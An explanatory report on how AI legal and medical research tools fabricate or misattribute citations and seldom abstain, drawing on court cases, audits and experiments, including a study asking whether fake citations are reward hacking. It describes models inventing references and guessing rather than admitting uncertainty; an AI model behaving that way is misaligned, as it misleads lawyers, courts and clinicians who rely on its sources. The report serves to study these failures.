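# Fabricated Citations and Missing Abstention in AI Legal and Medical Research Tools

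## How lawyers and doctors use citations, and how a citation can be wrong

AI research tools answer questions from lawyers and clinicians and cite court decisions, statutes or medical studies as support. Some of the cited works do not exist, and others do not support the claims they are cited for. The tools also tend to answer when a careful professional would report finding nothing adequate.

The problem became widely known in law in 2023, when a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with such citations. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who checked about 2.5 million published biomedical papers and found 4,046 references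 to nonexistent works in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. The audit did not establish how many of these references came from AI, since deliberate fraud and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) can also produce them.

Bad citations predate AI research tools. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind medical reference numbers may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

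### General chatbots and research tools

Lawyers and doctors put their questions to both general chatbots and research tools. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is not built specifically for law or medicine, and it may or may not search the web. Companies sell or offer research tools to professionals for finding and summarising legal authority or medical evidence. Legal examples include Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States.

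Both kinds of product contain a language model, a program that has learned from trillions of words of text to predict which words are likely to follow which. The model can turn a loosely worded question into a readable answer, but it has no documents to consult on its own, so a document search supplies them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. A model alone produces a year from what it retained in training, which may be plenty for a famous case and almost nothing for an obscure one. A system with search first finds the case in a database and then passes the date to the model. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Both legal tools named above use it, and a chatbot with web search does something similar, so the two kinds of product differ mostly in the collection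 they search and the customers they serve.

### What a citation does in law

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a court's ruling on a disputed point of law becomes part of the law that later courts apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes this as practical authority, meaning that later courts must follow the ruling because a court made it, even if they think it is mistaken. Citing such a case can therefore be enough to settle a legal question.

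Whether a court must follow an earlier decision depends on which court issued it. Wayne (2025), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a handout for Georgetown law students, explains that a federal court's decision binds only lower courts within its territory. A federal trial court in North Carolina must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court. A decision of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, is only persuasive to that trial court, so its weight depends on how convincing its reasoning is. State courts form separate systems, and federal trial and appeals courts do not bind them even when they sit in the same city.

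Some courts can overrule an earlier decision, which then loses its force, normally for past events as well as future ones. Only the holding of a judgment is binding, so lawyers separate this ruling, which resolves the legal dispute, from the judge's other remarks, called *obiter dicta*. A later court may also "distinguish" a precedent, meaning that it declines to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. A lawyer who relies on a case has to know all of this about it, but the citation itself gives little more than the court and the year.

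### What a citation does in medicine

A medical study gives a doctor a reason to believe something but does not bind them. The strength of that reason depends on the study's design, its participants and the precision of its result. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, starts randomised controlled trials at high certainty and observational studies at low certainty. Reviewers then lower the rating for faults such as bias or imprecision. Another such fault is indirectness, which means that the patients, treatment, comparison or outcome in the study differ from those in the clinical question (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 5*).

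Many such differences are harmless. Guyatt and colleagues note that the relative effect of a treatment seldom varies much with characteristics like age, so a study of somewhat older patients usually keeps its rating. Evidence can be usable even when the mismatch is large. A guideline on pancreatitis in children based its antibiotic recommendation on evidence from adults, which it described as limited, because there was very little evidence from children.

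A Sixth Circuit decision is either binding on a court or not, although a lawyer may still cite a non-binding decision for its reasoning. Whether a study supports a medical claim is often a matter of degree, and two competent reviewers can disagree about it. Misuse of a real study is therefore harder to score than misuse of a real case, at least when the legal dispute is about which court's decisions are binding.

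### From invented sources to outdated ones

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds. Jung and colleagues proposed a shorter list of checks for medical journals, which ask whether the work exists, whether its details match the record, and whether it supports the claim. A citation can also rely on authority that has lapsed. Together, these errors range roughly from those a reader can catch with one search to those that take knowledge of the field to catch.

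The most basic error is citing a source that does not exist. In a Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) describes an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* with 14 references, 12 of them invented. A single search exposes a reference like this, if someone runs it. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in which the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Invented titles can also look familiar. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a test of three chatbots on stem-cell research, the titles that ChatGPT made up were incomplete or slightly changed versions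 of real ones.

Some references attach the identifier of a real work to a different title. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. In medicine, the same error can occur with a DOI, the permanent identifier of an online article. In the experiment *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. It gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Anyone who checks only that the link opens will miss the error. Such a reference still counts as a fabricated citation, because the work it describes does not exist.

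A wrong page number is a less serious error. The source is real and may well support the claim, but not on the page cited. American judges care about page references more than outsiders might expect. A federal court in Ohio told a lawyer who had left them out that it would disregard any case cited without one. Medical editors treat a wrong page number as a technical error, comparable to a misspelt author's name.

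Altered quotations are harder to spot because a sentence may still read naturally after a word or two is changed. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts to punish bad-faith conduct, but the quoted words do not appear in it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) repeats a small medical example in which an article referred to "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

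A citation is misgrounded when the source is real and correctly described but does not support the claim. Someone has to read the source to find the error. In a Pennsylvania defamation case, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the point that a plaintiff must demonstrate the precise content and origin of the defamatory words, but the decision contains nothing on that point. An older medical paper asserted that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the condition. People made many such errors before chatbots existed. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies covering some 32,000 references to sources in medical writing from 1984 to 2022. About 16.9% misreported the source in some way and 8.0% did so seriously, with no improvement over time. Rates varied widely between studies, so the exact figures are less reliable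 than the general level, but a fair judgement of an AI tool has to allow for a human error rate well above zero.

A misgrounded citation can be subtler than these. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool could say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who believed the answer on day 40 would give up an appeal they still had time to file. The paper's other examples include a dissent cited as if it were the ruling, a trial court's decision presented as controlling, and a rule taken from another jurisdiction.

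The hardest error to notice is a citation to a source that once supported the claim but no longer does because of later events. Magesh and colleagues report an answer from Lexis+ AI that applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes the *Casey* test and that no court has overturned, rather than to *Casey* itself. A lawyer who looked up the status of the linked case would have found no problem.

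Medicine had a comparable episode during the covid-19 pandemic. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the antibody drug sotrovimab, and the combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to. Guyatt and colleagues recount that there were no new trials, but laboratory results were poor enough for the guideline panel to recommend strongly against the drugs. The original trials were sound and their reports remained accurate, but an answer that cited them to support treatment would now have been wrong, and a reader could not have discovered this from the papers.

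This order of difficulty applies to a human reader with access to the sources. Software can struggle with different errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check legal excerpts using search tools, it caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because freely available legal data was missing page information.

### Correctness and groundedness

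In these examples, whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the cited source supports it. Magesh and colleagues, who built a test of legal research tools around this distinction, call the first correctness and the second groundedness. They call an answer "ungrounded" if it cites nothing for its key claims, which is a different failing from citing the wrong source.

They illustrate the scheme with the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does. The Supreme Court so held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, and the ruling still stood on its eleventh anniversary after a failed bid to overturn it, according to The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026). *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on police questioning, has nothing to do with marriage. With one further case, the possible answers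 are these:

| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "Yes", citing *Obergefell* | "Yes", citing *Miranda* |
| **The claim is false** | "No", citing *Baker v. Nelson* | "No", citing *Miranda* or *Obergefell* |

A busy lawyer is most likely to miss the error in the answer "Yes, citing *Miranda*," because someone who already knows that the answer is yes has little reason to open the source. The brief then goes to court with a true statement and a citation that does not support it.

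The false but supported answer needs a third case, *Baker v. Nelson*, because neither *Obergefell* nor *Miranda* supports a "no". Schlager Group's *Obergefell v. Hodges* explains that the Supreme Court dismissed *Baker* in one sentence in 1972, on the ground that same-sex marriage raised no "substantial federal question". *Obergefell* explicitly overruled *Baker*, in a passage that KQED's *The U.S. Supreme Court on Same-Sex Marriage* reproduces. A tool that found *Baker* and summarised it faithfully would still get the law wrong.

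That answer would count as grounded in computer science, where researchers compare an answer only with the documents that the system received. Magesh and colleagues instead require authority that actually governs, and they score groundedness only when the answer is correct. Two figures for "groundedness" can therefore measure different things.

"Hallucination", a general word for false output, is even less precise. Magesh and colleagues use it for any response that is incorrect or misgrounded, which includes "Yes, citing *Miranda*". When Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations, they counted only cases that do not exist and cases whose name and number do not match, so the *Miranda* answer would not count as a hallucination.

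### Abstention and refusal

A tool can also fail to answer. Any such failure is a refusal, whatever the cause, such as a company policy against certain topics, a collection that leaves out the relevant country, or a technical fault. An abstention is a refusal to answer, or to cite, because the available evidence is not good enough. The user learns from an abstention that a search of this collection found no adequate support, but learns nothing about the evidence from a policy refusal. A test that counts abstentions together with other refusals cannot show whether a tool can detect weak evidence or just has narrow coverage.

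A false-premise question, which assumes something untrue, calls for a correction instead. For example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. A good answer would have been that the tool could find no such judge.

Abstention can also cover part of a question. In a small pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal prompts: one that stated the default rule, one that refused broadly, and one that gave only what the authority supported and named the conditions. The broad refusals made no unsupported claims, but they withheld procedural information that the sources did support. Because the pilot used hand-written answers, it illustrates partial abstention but cannot show how often real products behave in any of these ways.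 If a user asks about an appeal deadline without naming the other party, a tool can give both the 30-day and the 60-day rule, ask whether a federal agency was involved, and withhold the date until the user answers.

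## Why language models invent citations

A language model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely piece of text after another without looking up the source.

Liu and colleagues give "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)" as an example of an invented citation. Legal documents usually cite a case right after stating a rule, so a case name is likely to come next, and many real cases are named "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas". The rest of the citation consists of a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, page numbers, and the court and year in brackets. Legal text repeats this order so often that a model rarely gets it wrong.

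The numbers are harder. For a landmark case, the training text repeats the same volume and page many times, so those digits are by far the likeliest. For a case that appears once or twice, many numbers may be about equally likely, and the model still outputs one of them. Each new part also depends on the parts before it, which keeps the result consistent. Volume 995 really does contain decisions from 1993, but the reference belongs to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

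A language model assembles a medical reference the same way, from surnames, a title, a journal and a string of numbers. The arbitrary parts, such as DOIs, are the least reliable even when the work exists. In the experiment where GPT-4o wrote reviews on mental health, 38% of the DOIs it gave for real works were wrong, compared with 16% of the titles.

### Rare facts and rare topics

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a large body of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then adjusts the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining alone would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

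Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must then also write errors:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

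The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make this gap small. The middle term is also small for a fact like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the error rate in sorting true dates from false ones is near one half, so the formula gives an error rate in writing near 100%. By contrast, base models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

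For facts with no pattern, the bound is simpler, and the rate of plausible false statements should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

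The proof assumes error-free training text and a single way of writing each fact. Both assumptions make the model's task easier, so the rate should be higher in real conditions. The proof also assumes that the facts are random and independent of each other, and that the model is well calibrated, which post-training can change. A system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

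When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the theorem does not explain invented references well, although *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presented an earlier version of it, opened with nonexistent article titles as its example. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, though they do not test this. The original argument may fit routine trial-court rulings better, since few people mention them again.

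The evidence is better for the looser claim that models invent more references on less familiar topics. In the June 2025 GPT-4o experiment, 6% of the references on major depression did not exist, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which both have a much smaller literature. Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, fabrication rose from 17% in a general overview to 46% in a review of digital treatments, but for body dysmorphic disorder it was lower in the specialised review. The researchers generated only one review of each kind, so a single unusual output could have changed these figures considerably.

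In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references in four scientific fields. Every model's share of invented references was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when it was asked for recent work. Older, well-known papers have had more time to accumulate mentions in the training text, so this result also fits the explanation based on rarity.

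### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to leave out references it cannot reproduce reliably. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Abstaining can score better than a low-confidence guess only if the test gives credit for abstaining or deducts points for errors.

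This result assumes that the test-taker knows the grading rule, does not know the correct answers and aims for the highest expected score. It explains how real models behave only if developers also select and adjust models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

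The grading rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which four leading models of late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors and accuracy for all four. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who judged the safeguard by accuracy would have rejected it.

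A version of the same safeguard improved every model's score when the prompt included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

These experiments used short questions with one right answer. References in a legal memo or a literature review are a different kind of output, and benchmarks seldom grade them directly. The same argument applies to them if the people or programs that rate answers during training prefer answers with references and do not check whether the references exist.

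### What happens when the user asks for citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether invented references are a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here the measure would be how well sourced an answer looks.

The study used 900 questions, split equally among US federal case law, medicine and other academic literature. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known sources, a third about real but rarely cited ones, and a third about sources that do not exist. Twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered every question without searching documents. They came from three families, each with a base model and three successive stages of post-training. The largest model had 70 billion parameters.

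Each model received every question in four forms: alone, with a request for at least two academic citations, with an instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, and with a request for a long, detailed answer. This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi checked the citations against scholarly and legal databases, then had a language model with web search examine the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, so the rates below are shares of answers, not citations.

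Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they stopped citing anything. Asking post-trained models for a long answer produced a rate of about 45%, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

The fall may not occur in all base models. Naboulsi later added three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Adding the three models barely changed the rise found in post-trained models.

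Part of this rise occurs because answers with more citations have more chances to include an invented one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the larger set, the difference between base and post-trained models shrank considerably but did not disappear.

Asking for citations also narrowed the gap between well-known and rarely cited sources. With the question alone, the fabrication rate across all twelve models was 16% for well-known sources and 29% for rarely cited ones. When the prompt asked for citations, the rates rose to 45% and 51%. A model may reproduce the well-known source correctly and then invent a second because the prompt asked for two, although the study did not test this explanation.

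The rates by field also combine base and post-trained models:

| Field | Question alone | Citations requested | Told to admit uncertainty | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal case law | 17.87% | 53.74% | 7.65% | 22.20% |
| Medicine | 43.52% | 54.47% | 14.54% | 43.94% |
| Other academic literature | 38.71% | 48.42% | 11.33% | 45.33% |

The low figure for fabricated legal citations with the question alone is probably an underestimate. Naboulsi could not verify 9.4% of the legal citations, against 0.15% of the medical ones, and did not count unverified citations as fabricated. The checking model also could not access the main free database of court opinions, so it may have accepted real case names with the wrong volume or page.

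#### Fewer citations, but few admissions of uncertainty

The instruction to admit uncertainty, which told models to "say so plainly rather than guessing", cut fabrication by more than half in law and by two thirds in medicine. Naboulsi describes the rate of explicit abstention as near zero, but the models cited sources less often. The share of answers containing any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

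Among the answers that still cited something, the share with an invented citation fell much less, from roughly 49% to 35%. By these figures, about four fifths of the improvement came from answers that stopped citing anything. The omissions were at least somewhat selective. Fabrication fell from 55% to 14% on questions about nonexistent sources and from 29% to 8% on rarely cited sources, but only from 16% to 11% on well-known ones.

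An answer with no citations is safer than one with false citations, but a lawyer cannot tell from it whether a search for authority would succeed. Larger models may respond differently to a prompt that allows them to abstain. Naboulsi cites an experiment by Ren and colleagues in which leading 2026 models abstained on 27.3% of science problems when the prompt allowed it, up from zero.

#### Reward hacking or obedience

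Naboulsi registered a more specific prediction before running the models. If training rewards convincing references, fabrication should rise most on questions about real but obscure sources, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. The estimated rate on these questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of training, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known sources. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, the chance was 83% and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, which is moderate evidence against the prediction.

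A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model that complies with a request for two citations but cannot check them will invent some, even if training never rewarded it for false references. The request for a long answer rules out length as the whole explanation, but it does not distinguish instruction-following from reward hacking. Distinguishing them would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

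Naboulsi showed that careless grading would favour the models that fabricate more. A simple scoring program, trained on surface features and not on whether citations existed, preferred post-trained answers to base-model answers in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 52%, close to chance, because the program was rewarding the number of references rather than how convincing they looked.

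In one test, a small program read the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given one real and one invented citation, the program picked out the invented one about 89% of the time. A similar program trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. So the model's internal activity contains some information about which references are invented, but this does not mean the model recognises them as false.

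The exact rates are less certain than the differences between prompts. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, about a fifth of the citations the process flagged as fabricated were real, and it missed about a fifth of the invented ones. An early version of the process, which accepted too many false citations as real, showed a smaller but still large rise in post-trained models, from 31.7% to 57.2%. The study did not measure misgrounded citations, and it included no closed commercial models, so its rates do not describe the leading chatbots.

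### Newer models and the work of checking

Liu and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT, which many people without a lawyer use. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been its default, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

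These are shares of citations, so they look lower than Naboulsi's shares of answers. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being invented, a document with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation. At 1.23% per citation, that chance would be about 22%.

The newer models also cited more cases per document, which adds work even when the error rate falls. Suppose one model writes 10 citations with a 4% error rate and another writes 40 with a 1% error rate. Both produce the same number of invented cases on average, but the second document takes four times as many lookups because nothing in the text marks the invented ones. If the lawyer skips the lookups, the other side's lawyers and the court have to do them.

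The cases are also less familiar. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. An experienced lawyer may recognise a landmark case on sight but will have to look up an obscure one. The lawyer may still want the obscure case in the draft because it may be the better authority for the point. Rarity alone cannot explain the trend in errors, however, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rates of invention.

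Naser found that progress between generations was just as uneven for scientific references. Among small models, the share of invented references fell from 45.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The invented counts probably include some real references, because Naser counted any reference without a close database match as invented, and a check of 75 of these found that 8 existed. The newest model in the ChatGPT experiment is from late 2025, so the experiment doesn't cover the models OpenAI released in 2026.

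## How retrieval from a database changes the errors

The experiments on invented citations mostly tested models that had no documents to consult. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies documents, which reduces the need to invent references, but the system can now make errors when it searches for documents, reads them and links claims to them.

The question about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, which Lexis+ AI answered with the real case *Luther v. Locke*, can illustrate these steps. LexisNexis publishes few details of its system, so any account of what happened at each step is partly inferred from how RAG systems normally work.

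### Preparing the documents

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects documents, splits them into passages and indexes the passages. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 120 tokens. A split can separate a rule from its exception. For example, one passage might give the 30-day deadline for appeals and the next the 60-day deadline for cases involving federal agencies. A system that retrieves only the first passage can then give the wrong deadline in a federal agency case and cite a real source for it.

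The text of a judgment also stays the same after a higher court reverses it, so the index needs separate data on each case's status. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, cite an estimate that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. The tool they built with New Jersey's public defender office searches the office's past briefs and guidance instead of all case law, partly because a broader search could return reversed decisions.

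Medical indexes need similar data on retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In more than 80% of cases, the models classified the article as not retracted. In a test by MIT Technology Review, the literature-search tool Consensus cited 18 retracted papers. After the company began using retraction data from several sources, the tool cited only five of them.

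Retraction data will not flag sound studies that later events have made outdated, such as the trials of covid-19 antibodies that stopped working against omicron. An index limited to abstracts can also miss details such as which patients a trial excluded or its rarer side effects, which may appear only in the full text.

### Searching and ranking

The system may reword a question before searching. A keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A semantic search converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. Either way, the system ranks the passages and keeps the top few.

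No passage could answer the Wilgarten question, but a semantic search always has a closest match. Magesh and colleagues think *Luther v. Locke* came up because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in the court's roughly 900-word order. Developers can make the tool report finding nothing when no passage reaches a minimum match score, but a wrong passage can also score well.

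Similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. A Sixth Circuit decision may match a North Carolina lawyer's question more closely than the Fourth Circuit decision that binds the local court. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Public defenders had the same problem with "reverse 404(b)", the use of another person's past acts to help clear a defendant. The semantic search returned only the ordinary rule 404(b), which prosecutors typically use to introduce the defendant's own past acts. Stammbach and colleagues tested eight search models on 170 real queries from defenders, and the best model put only 37% of the relevant paragraphs in its top five results.

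In medicine, a search can rank a trial in adults above one in children for a question about children, because the two abstracts are otherwise nearly identical. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cruder mismatch, in which a search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Medical experts judged the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions and found that only 21.8% of the passages contained information needed for a good answer, and that for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did.

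Rewording the question can help, but the new wording depends on the model's first guess. In one child's case, the model guessed parvovirus and searched for that, so it missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

The choice of search model can matter more than the choice of language model. Butler and Butler (*Legal RAG Bench*, 2026) combined three semantic search models with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The best search model found the right passage for 86% of the questions, and the other two for 52% and 53%. On average, 94% of answers were correct with the best search model and about 75% with the others, while the two language models differed by less than two percentage points. The researchers' own company makes the winning search model, so the size of its lead needs independent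 confirmation.

They also worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the right passages, which makes the test hard for keyword search because it relies on matching words. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from the legal texts, which probably favours keyword search. On the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), their keyword search retrieved passages supporting 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with about 66% for semantic search. Lawyers type both short references such as "803(c)(27)" and full questions, so a tool that offers only one kind of search will handle some of their queries badly.

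### Writing the answer

The system adds the selected passages to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Lexis+ AI treated Wilgarten as real and named him as the author of *Luther v. Locke*. It then wrote that the plaintiff had tried to appeal "Judge Ellis's decision", which hardly fits with Wilgarten being the author. A third judge, Leonie Brinkema, actually wrote the order. It was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it.

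Even with the right passage, a model can attribute a statement in it to the wrong party. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the virtual world Second Life, the court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise users' intellectual property. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported this as the court's own position. In a separate error, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, which struck the law down.

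Medical answers can cite a study for a claim it did not examine. GPT-4o told a user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safest.

Magesh and colleagues compared the tools' false or misgrounded answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of these answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers could not see exactly which passages the model had received. Still, better search would probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

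Retrieved passages can also make a capable model worse. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the share of GPT-4o's answers that experts rated factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. Retrieval also lowered the newer GPT-5.4's accuracy on published diagnostic cases by five percentage points. Rewording the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages recovered most of that loss, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly better without documents. Strong models have already learned much of the medicine in such tests, so the passages add little and can distract. Retrieval is more useful for new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which the tests rarely covered.

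### Adding the links

Software then turns the citations into links. Some systems have the model mark its sources as it writes, while others match sources to sentences afterwards. The link to *Luther v. Locke* led to the case named in the answer.

A safeguard against citing overruled cases can make errors harder to spot. When asked about an old doctrine on the powers of courts of equity, Westlaw's tool stated an exception without citing a source. The wording came from a Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool withholds citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but keeps the sentences based on them. If so, the reader sees the false statement without the warning flag.

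### Fewer invented sources, more misused ones

A model without retrieval has to generate the case name, volume and page from memory. In a RAG system, the model can point to a retrieved passage, and software can copy those details from the database. According to a McGill University article, Consensus says every paper it cites is "guaranteed to be real". If so, the remaining risk is that the tool misreads a real paper.

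This protection depends on the model citing what the search found. In the medical experiment, 89% of GPT-4o's references came from retrieved passages, compared with 65% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers checked whether a sample of the remaining references existed. If that sample was typical, about 1.5% of all GPT-4o's references and about 27% of Llama's could not be confirmed to exist.

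For both models, fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant to the question. The others were not necessarily all misgrounded, because a passage can support a side remark that the answer did not need. But retrieval clearly encourages misgrounding. The model has a handful of real sources that may not answer the question, so the easiest citation to produce is a real source that does not quite support the claim.

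These errors take longer to catch than an invented case, because the citation leads to a real source, which the reader then has to compare with the claim. Anyone who looked for the judge's name on the order would have seen that the Wilgarten answer was wrong, but catching the *Bragg* error takes a careful reading of who was speaking. Readers can rarely spot the problem from the claim alone. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, experts still rated 95% of its statements factual, compared with 97% when the passage was relevant.

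### Eight legal systems tested in Luxembourg

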